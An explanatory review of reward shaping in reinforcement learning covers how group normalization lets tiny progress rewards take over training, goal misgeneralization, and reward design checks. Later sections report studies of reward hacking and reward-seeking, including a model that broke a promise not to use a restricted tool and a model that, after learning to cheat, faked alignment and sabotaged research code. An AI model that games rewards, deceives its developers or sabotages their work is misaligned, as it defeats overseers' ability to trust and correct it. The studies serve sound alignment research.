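Wu and colleagues also tested the same models on seven sets of factual questions that required searching Wikipedia. Among the 7B models, the one trained with partial credit had been the best at travel planning but did worst on these questions. It averaged 36.7%, compared with 38.7% for the model rewarded only for success and 41.9% for the model before reinforcement learning.

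## Why can a very small progress reward take over training?

A small extra reward can take over training when every rollout in a group fails. The task's own reward is then tied, so the rollouts differ only in the extra reward, and group normalization makes the size of that reward irrelevant. Designers often give an extra reward a small weight to limit the harm it can do, but this doesn't limit its influence in such a group, even if success earns 1 and the extra reward never exceeds 0.01.

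### How the weight cancels

Suppose a model fails all four of its rollouts on a task, and their extra scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.03 and their standard deviation is about 0.022, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a weight of 0.01, the rewards, the mean and the standard deviation are all ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same.

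In general, if w is the weight and sᵢ is the extra score of rollout i,

Aᵢ = (w·sᵢ − w·s̄) / (w·σ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the extra scores. (Training programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.000001, the weight has to fall to about 0.000004 before the advantages in this example halve.)

The weight matters again as soon as one rollout succeeds. If the fourth rollout also earns 1 for success, the advantages of the best and worst failures differ by only 0.09 with a weight of 0.1, and by 0.009 with a weight of 0.01, because the success accounts for nearly all of the spread in rewards. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same contrast between mixed groups and unanimous ones, where every answer in its unanimous groups earns the full main reward. So an extra reward can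 also take over on tasks that the model always solves.

This amplification is partly why partial credit helps on hard tasks, but it strengthens an extra reward whether or not that reward encourages progress toward the goal.

### Agents that stayed where nothing surprised them

Wang tested an extra reward for improvement in an agent's predictions, rather than for progress on the task. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps and got a reward of 10 for success. At every step it also predicted parts of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

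After training, each agent played 140 games:

| Model | Success without the prediction reward | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 17.9% | 0% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| 8B | 45.0% | 0% |

The agents' predictions became almost perfect. A collapsed 1.7B agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so a designer tracking only invalid moves would have thought it was improving. The paper's title, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, refers to similar behavior in an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

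The collapse reinforces itself because, as the agent succeeds less often, more groups contain only failures, and the prediction reward controls more of the training. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from a little over half to 100%, where the task reward had no influence. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division by the spread, but it didn't recover in 50 updates because there were no successes left to learn from.

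Reducing the weight made no difference, as the algebra predicts. These are the results for the 4B model, with success averaged over the last six tests during training:

| Weight | Size of the advantages in all-fail groups | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |

The prediction reward can take over even when the task rewards within a group aren't exactly tied. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. The prediction reward still reduced the 4B agent's success rate from 60.0% to 0.5% in a store with 1,000 products, and from 28.5% to 0.5% in one with 1.18 million. Wang attributes this to task scores varying too little within groups to outweigh the variation in prediction rewards.

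### Why a bounded total gave no protection

The prediction reward was a difference reward, so it could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, while success was worth 10. But that limit doesn't keep its effect small in a group where every attempt fails. The totals in the four-rollout example were also tiny, and normalization still stretched them to ±1.34.

Wang's software pooled the rewards for all the individual steps in a group's four attempts, up to 200 of them, and normalized those instead of the attempts' totals. If the prediction score keeps alternating between 0.5 and 0.9, the step rewards are 0.04, −0.04, 0.04 and so on. These nearly cancel in the total, but after normalization the steps have advantages of about ±1. Pooling also explains the advantages of 7 to 9, since normalizing only four totals can't produce an advantage above 2.

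Judging each step only by its own reward also defeats the purpose of a difference reward. The previous score is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent does best by making its next prediction as accurate as possible, just as it would under a level reward. If the score drops later, the penalty falls on the step where it drops.

The potential-based theorem didn't apply because a potential has to depend on the state, not on the policy. This score depended on the agent's own predictions, so two agents in the same kitchen could have different scores.

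The theorem also concerns expected return, and dividing by the spread can change where training settles even if the rewards stay the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates this effect for a bonus that encourages varied answers. With groups of four, the probability of one of two answers should settle at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

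### Other ways to normalize

Wang kept the prediction reward and changed how training handled it. The middle columns of this table give the advantage of the best of the four failed rollouts from the earlier example, and the last gives the 4B agent's success rate in ALFWorld:

| Method | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.01 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean and divide by its spread | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.7% |
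| Subtract the mean only | 0.03 | 0.003 | 52.9% |
| Drop groups with no success | 0 | 0 | 40.7% |
| Normalize each reward separately, then apply the weights | 0.13 | 0.013 | 27.9% and 32.1% (two runs) |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still didn't help. An agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward succeeded 57.9% of the time. With 140 games per agent, each success rate is uncertain by about 8 points, so the gap between 52.9% and 57.9% may be noise.

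The last method in the table follows *GDPO* (2026), which normalizes each reward within its group, adds the results and then normalizes the sums across the whole batch. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a reward that is constant within a group contributes zero, so only the extra reward contributes in an all-fail group. The extra reward's weight now affects the advantages there, because the last division uses the whole batch. But the method still exaggerates small differences. Extra scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Wang blames this for the poor results.

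Normalizing each reward separately can still be better than adding the rewards first. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined two rewards on very different scales. Adding them first gave one about ten times as much influence on the update as the other and lowered accuracy. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) goes further and prevents the extra reward from ranking a rollout with a low main reward above one with a high main reward. This protection has no effect when every rollout in a group fails, however, because they all get the same main reward.

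Wang also tried other training algorithms, with one run each. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the group's spread, avoided the collapse. So did REINFORCE++, which divides by the spread of the whole batch. Successes on other tasks keep that spread large, though this would presumably help less if almost every task in the batch failed. GiGPO, which compares smaller groups of steps but still divides by their spread, collapsed.

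Phasing out the reward worked only if it happened early. With a slow schedule, the agent's performance began to decline while the reward's weight was still about 0.068, and it never recovered. A faster schedule avoided the collapse by reducing the weight to zero during the early period when the agent was still improving.

### Can a designer predict which rewards are dangerous?

Wang proposes that an extra reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups and that variation dominates the advantages. A reward that soon becomes the same for every rollout in a group stops affecting the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes it.

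The experiments give this criterion mixed support. A reward for the agent's stated confidence fits it well. Confidence was high from the start, so the reward hardly varied, and the agent didn't collapse. But a reward for correctly recalling information kept varying, and that agent still succeeded 44.3% of the time, about the same as the 44.1% average without an extra reward. A gains-only reward for prediction accuracy also kept varying, and it lowered success to 32.1% without causing a collapse.

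Wang had predicted that the gains-only reward would be safe, because its variation should disappear once the agent predicts perfectly. The agent never reached perfect prediction, and Wang changed the criterion to cover all of training instead of only the end. Random rewards with the same amount of variation reduced success but didn't cause a collapse either, so Wang added a second condition, that the agent must be able to influence the signal. The recall and gains-only rewards meet both conditions, yet neither led to a collapse. Meeting the criterion is therefore a reason to be careful with a reward, but it doesn't reliably predict a collapse. The runs recorded only batch averages, so Wang couldn't directly measure how much of the variation within a group came from the extra reward.

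The evidence for the collapse itself is much stronger. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the standard normalization collapsed, apart from those in a synthetic environment where the agents barely succeeded anyway. Wang also registered the predictions before the runs finished and published the code. However, Wang is a single independent researcher who used one family of models and a quarter of the usual training budget, and most variants had only one run.

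### The same failure with length penalties

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, reproduced the effect with a different reward and model family. Qwen2.5-1.5B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a grade-school math problem, and every answer, right or wrong, was penalized by up to 0.3 for length. If every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest got the highest reward. After 40 updates, accuracy had fallen from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% over four runs, and answers had shrunk to a few tokens. Maximum penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 also caused a collapse.

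Removing the division by the spread kept accuracy at 71.8%. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 0% with the division and reached 67.5% without it, although each of these results comes from one run.

Dropping all-fail groups also worked, raising accuracy to 75.4%, but the program has to identify those groups by whether the answers were correct. When it dropped only groups whose total rewards were identical, most all-fail groups stayed in because the length penalty gave their failed answers different total rewards, and accuracy fell to 4.0%.

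Amplification didn't always cause harm. When Yu changed the extra reward to favor longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the expected format, accuracy stayed at about 74% in one run of each. Yu suggests that extreme shortening does harm because it removes the answer, whereas padding leaves it in place.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed when the reward included a term for the length of wrong answers, with a weight of only 0.01. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. This result is weaker evidence because one of two runs without the length term also collapsed. The printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of the length penalty the paper describes.

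### Is exact progress safe?

Hu and colleagues, who built long tasks backward from known answers, agree that the weight of their progress reward cancels when every rollout in a group fails. They argue that this is safe in their case because they measure exact progress toward the correct result. If the measure ranks failures correctly, amplifying the reward should push the agent in the right direction. More progress should also lead to more successes and fewer groups where every rollout fails, which is the reverse of what happened to Wang's agents.

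However, Hu and colleagues may not have tested whether amplified progress rewards are safe. They describe subtracting the group's mean at each turn and don't mention dividing by the spread, but their table of training settings cites a formula that includes the division. If they only subtracted the mean, the weight of 0.25 still scaled down the progress rewards, so the absence of a collapse isn't evidence that amplified ones are safe. They also used the same weight in every run.

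An exact measure of the work can also leave out something the task requires, such as submitting the result. In the group of eight retail rollouts described earlier, the one that completed the database without submitting it made the most progress. Group normalization would therefore give it the largest advantage, while the two that submitted incomplete databases would get no credit for submitting. A successful rollout in the group would correct this, because passing requires submission, but none of the measured groups contained one.

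## Do systems trained on progress rewards come to pursue progress for its own sake?

Systems trained on progress rewards might come to pursue progress for its own sake, but this appears to be untested. A brief search found no experiment that trains the same system with and without a progress reward and then compares the goals it pursues in new situations. Other experiments show that trained systems can pick up proxy goals, including steps toward the intended goal, but they don't show whether rewarding those steps makes this more or less likely.

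Having a proxy goal is different from reward hacking. The bicycle that rode in circles was visibly failing in training. A system with a proxy goal may finish every training task and earn the full terminal reward, and the problem then appears only when circumstances change. Agnes the Dalmatian, for example, earned all her meat whether she was trying to jump high or to reach the highest stripe.

Here, a system pursues something if its behavior keeps bringing that thing about when the situation changes. The system doesn't need feelings or awareness of a goal.

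### When the marker and the goal go together

Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns the same reward as a mouse that always finds the cheese, except in one maze out of 100.

Now suppose the designer adds a milestone reward of 0.5 for reaching the corner, since the cheese is usually there. In the one maze where the cheese is somewhere else, the totals without discounting are:

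| Behavior | Reward for cheese only | With 0.5 for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Only to the corner | 0 | 0.5 |
| To the corner, then the cheese | 1 | 1.5 |

The extra reward halves what the mouse loses by ignoring the cheese. It also makes detouring through the corner the best behavior, so training favors visiting the corner even in a mouse that always finds the cheese.

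Turning the milestone into a potential would subtract the 0.5 at the end and restore the values in the first column, but it still wouldn't determine which goal the mouse learns. In the 99 ordinary mazes, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese are equally good with or without the potential. The potential can only influence which of the two training finds first.

A marker can also gain strength without any payment. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be 1 if an attempt shows some behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. Then

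change in the behavior's frequency = covariance of ω and s

For example, suppose 60% of attempts pass through the corner, and an update makes those attempts 1.1 times as likely on average and the others 0.85 times as likely. Corner visits rise to 66%, and the covariance is 0.06. The formula gives the same result whether the visits caused the reward or just accompanied it. Soubki and colleagues compare this to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which developed floppy ears and curled tails even though he bred them only for tameness.

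Rewarding a marker of progress makes the marker itself a source of reward, when before it only accompanied reward. As with half-right answers, training reinforces a behavior more often if it is already common, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this to predict how a model's behaviors will change under GRPO. Markers are often easier to reach than goals, so early in training, behavior that reaches a rewarded marker can be more common and therefore reinforced more often.

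### Running right instead of getting the coin

A well-known example of a proxy goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still handled the obstacles skillfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from failures in which an agent stops being competent in new surroundings.

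Langosco and colleagues studied an agent with one component that chose actions and another that predicted future reward, and found that the two had learned different proxy goals. A trained system may therefore not have a single goal.

Putting the coin somewhere else in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent the problem. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin and not for moving right, so proxy goals can arise without a progress reward.

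A proxy goal can also be temporary. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent searching for cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then went reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later headed directly for the cheese. The episodes with randomly placed cheese gave it a strong incentive to move past the second stage. With fewer of them, or a shorter training run, it might have remained at that stage.

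### How rare do the exceptions have to be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with proofs and experiments. It divides game levels into ordinary levels, where every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one, and distinguishing levels, where an agent that pursues the proxy can miss some of the intended reward.

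Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels are distinguishing levels, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, this policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly. Such a policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

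After training, the mix of levels changes. If a share β of the new levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C on each of them by pursuing the proxy, it can lose more than βC on average. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterward. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't model which nearly optimal policies a learner tends to find.

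Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest when the cheese is far from the corner, so an adversary that looks for high regret will keep moving the cheese there. The second theorem concerns policies that come within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret. Any such policy is also within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels. (The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Some policy is then best on every level at once, so the smallest worst-case regret is 0.)

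The experiments used three maze games. Under ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed mix, the agents needed roughly this share of distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
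| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods usually needed fewer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked with 1%. The most advanced one, which edited old levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

The best possible return can't be calculated for most real tasks. When the same method had to estimate that return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return there by luck, which made the estimates misleading.

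Keys and Chests is the closest of the three to a progress reward, because collecting a key is a real step toward opening a chest. The ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and agents that had learned the proxy goal spent too much effort collecting keys they could never use. An agent can therefore come to pursue an intermediate step even if the designer rewards only the final one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels and the training method, but did not test whether adding a reward for each key would make agents collect even more unusable keys.

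The theorems and experiments both assume that the reward favors the intended goal on the levels that distinguish it from the proxy goal. A progress reward can break this assumption. If the agent gets a reward of 0.5 for reaching the corner, the best policy under the training reward visits the corner wherever the cheese is, and the agent would learn this detour more thoroughly from a method that minimizes regret under that reward.

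### When exceptions are common but the task is hard

Soubki and colleagues found a proxy that persisted even when far more than a tenth of the training cases were exceptions, so designers can't assume that the thresholds in these games apply elsewhere.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain option, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% across runs, and also trained a version without hints. They then tested each trained model on 512 new questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

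Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. A random hint on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so the 10% and 25% hints were no better than guessing.

When the hints were right half the time, half of the training questions were exceptions, in which following the hint gave the wrong answer. The mouse needed exceptions in only about 10% of its mazes. This is probably because copying a letter is easy, while calculating (36 + 22) × 6 without writing out any steps is hard for such a small model. If so, the number of exceptions a designer needs depends on how much harder the goal is to learn than the marker. This is worrying for progress markers, which designers usually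 choose because they are easier to reach than the goal.

### Could a progress reward prevent proxy goals?

On the other hand, a good progress reward could lead the learner to the intended strategy before it settles on an accidental one. A learner with only a terminal reward has to find its first successes by accident, and it may find them in an odd way. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a reward can only evaluate the behaviors and motivations that come up during exploration.

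A difference reward for the distance to the cheese, measured along the actual route, could also make better use of the cases where the cheese is not in the corner. The more consistently the mouse heads for the corner, the more often every attempt in a group fails in these cases. If only reaching the cheese is rewarded, training then has no signal to correct the mouse. The difference reward would penalize every step in the wrong direction and could distinguish between the failed attempts.

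This argument requires two things. First, the training set has to include cases where the goal and the proxy differ. If the cheese is in the corner of every maze, the distance to the cheese always equals the distance to the corner, so even a perfect measure of progress can't distinguish the two goals. Second, the measure has to stay accurate in the cases where they differ. The distance to the cheese does, but a reward for reaching the corner doesn't. A count of completed subgoals wouldn't either if the task had changed so that those subgoals no longer helped.

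So a reward for exact progress and a reward for signs of progress could have opposite effects on the goal a system learns. Both arguments are plausible, but only a direct comparison could show how large either effect is.

### Does a trained system pursue reward itself?

Much of the debate about learned goals goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They argued that when a trained system searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, that objective can differ from the one used in training. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors. It scores well in training because sweeping makes the floor clean. Later, it would scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again if it had the chance, pursuing progress for its own sake. This resembles the reward loops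 discussed earlier, except that the robot would keep doing it after training had ended and there was no more reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a system trained with reward will want reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded after picking up trash, training strengthens its tendency to pick up trash, and the robot may never form any idea of reward. If Turner is right, rewarding an agent for collecting keys would tend to make it pursue keys rather than reward, so his argument doesn't rule out the goals discussed in this section.

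*Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, accepts that a model could in principle earn high reward without any concept of reward, for example by memorizing good actions for every training task. But researchers have seen models reason about how to get reward even though nobody trained them to, so the essay examines when to expect this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, takes a similar approach with its "behavioral selection model", in which a motivation is more likely to end up controlling an AI's behavior if it leads to actions that training reinforces, and also if the AI was inclined toward it from the start.

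Redwood's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. The test count gives partial credit. An agent that wants tests to pass and an agent that wants reward would both do well on it, so that part of the reward does little to favor either. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training favors equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, is more pessimistic. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training already produces models that want high scores, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

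A reader's reply to *Physics of RL* distinguishes three goals an agent could learn. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make someone healthier and rewards it based on the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The agent could learn to care about the person's health. It could learn to raise those three measurements by any means, including forcing the person to exercise. Or it could learn to pursue the reward signal itself.

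Pursuing progress for its own sake is the second of these, but most recent experiments on language models study something closer to the third. An agent that pursues reward should lose interest in steps once it learns that they no longer count toward its reward, while an agent that pursues the steps themselves should keep taking them.

### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) based a test on that kind of prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define a reward-seeking model as one that changes its behavior according to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program or another model.

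They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy of the model read that graders reward one style of Python code and that users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = how often the first copy used a style its grader liked − how often the second copy used that same style, which its grader disliked

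If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. Setting the grader against the user matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt the style on the assumption that users would like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late stages. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

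They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. In one of these models, the gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This is good evidence that the o3 run made the model more sensitive to what graders want. But Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run, not runs with different kinds of reward, so we can't tell from the result whether progress rewards strengthen or weaken the effect. A model that follows its grader also isn't attached to any particular marker, since it switches styles when it believes the grader has switched.

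### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Langosco and colleagues suggested more varied training as a remedy for proxy goals, because a proxy that works in some levels will fail in others. But the strategy of doing whatever the grader rewards works in every training task, so variety may not remove it and could even favor it.

*Physics of RL* makes this precise with a toy model. Each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about the reward or task-specific skills, and the system improves at whichever approach it uses more. What it learns in one task transfers partly to similar tasks. If reasoning about the reward gives better results on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills, training on enough kinds of tasks makes it the dominant approach, even if it was rare at first. The rarer it was, the more kinds of tasks this takes.

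The essay presents this as a hypothesis and calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking approach at all. One reader objected that the model ignores the effort of learning skills. If reasoning about reward also requires the task-specific skills, the system might do better to improve those skills and skip the reasoning. Another reader suggested that reward-seeking probably arises when the reward depends only on the result, and that also rewarding on-task behavior might help. That would support some progress rewards, but the suggestion isn't backed by an experiment.

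Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several models and training setups. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is about how varied the tasks are and doesn't cover the effect of adding rewards for progress within them.

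If the prediction is right, training a model on many kinds of tasks could make it more likely to seek reward and less likely to become attached to one marker of progress, since a marker such as passing tests exists only in some tasks. A model trained almost entirely on tasks with that marker would be more likely to pursue progress itself.

### How far does learned cheating spread?

A model's score can rise while it learns the wrong thing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as copying text to improve an automatic score or appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests. In some cases, the models' normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

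Learning a shortcut on one task can affect a model's behavior well beyond that task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the code for the research project itself.

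A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. The model often cheated on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. But it would comply with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

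Both studies deliberately gave the model chances to cheat, and neither tested whether progress rewards change what it learns. A model that cheats is also failing at its task, whereas a model that pursues progress might have done every training task properly. In the 2025 study, when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehavior. Rewarding the same behavior led to different conduct elsewhere, depending on how the instructions described that behavior, so the form of a reward may not be enough to predict the goal a model learns.

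## How can a designer test or limit a progress reward?

Most designers seem to choose rewards by trial and error. They train a system, watch what it does and adjust the reward values. A few simple tests can catch many bad progress rewards before or during training. A designer can also limit a reward's influence, although each limit has a drawback.

### Rewards that prefer a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. They studied ten in detail and usually wrote to the authors, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and task. At least 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. That penalty would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic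 driver. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail kept the extra rewards separate from the task's own reward or came with an argument that the best policy stayed the same.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Four are for faults in the reward itself: shaping without a guarantee, ranking a worse drive above a better one, allowing too much risk, and loopholes that trained systems exploit. The other four are for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

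A designer can check a reward by comparing the total it gives a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total it gives a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car. In an example from Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the reward is +1 for each stretch of road and −1 for a crash, so a car that drives four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. Nine of the papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crashing car the higher total.

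A reward that scores a crash below parking may still encourage driving when a crash is too likely. If success earns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for the nine published rewards. None required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, although one was written for a racing game.

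A large crash penalty can also teach an inexperienced agent never to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had also used trial and error. The researchers also tested whether a reward tuned this way works only with the algorithm the designer used.

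The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, so drinking was progress toward eating. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, that it spent not hungry. The designer had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

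Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by true score, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. With one reward, agents were not hungry for an average of about 46 steps per episode under one algorithm and almost none under another. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs, but still large.

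They also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these, 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. For 53%, the best policy under the submitted reward was wrong in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being both, and rewarded that state with 0.3 per step. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever, like the robot that collects a level reward next to the door. Most participants (83%) ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

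Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest arrangement. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is lenient, because the discarded reward had to do better by only four steps per 200-step episode, and each participant had several chances to meet it. But some gaps were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training and submitted one that scored 1,031 under the same algorithm.

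### Score some bad behaviors before training

A designer can test any progress reward by writing down a successful attempt and several bad ones, then calculating the return of each. For the robot and the door, the bad attempts could include stepping back and forth, standing next to the door and driving into a dead end. If any bad attempt earns a higher return than the successful one, the reward needs fixing.

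Knox and colleagues left out discounting when they compared drives. A designer can repeat the calculation with the discount used in training, which strongly affects how much a loop is worth. Comparing the failures with each other also helps, because group normalization trains on the differences between them when every attempt fails.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, ran this kind of test on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot was supposed to carry four units of dirt to a bin, but its reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty. One hand-written program covered the dirt with rugs, and another delivered it to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the covering program scored 24.0 on the sensor and the delivery program scored 23.9, although the covering program delivered nothing and the delivery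 program delivered an average of 3.6 units. The test showed before any training that the reward didn't favor delivering the dirt over covering it.

This finds only the bad behaviors that someone thinks of, as do *TEV*'s 14 tests for cheating. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that checking by hand for everything a reward might encourage is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviors matches a person's, but the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

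### Train a control and plot success separately

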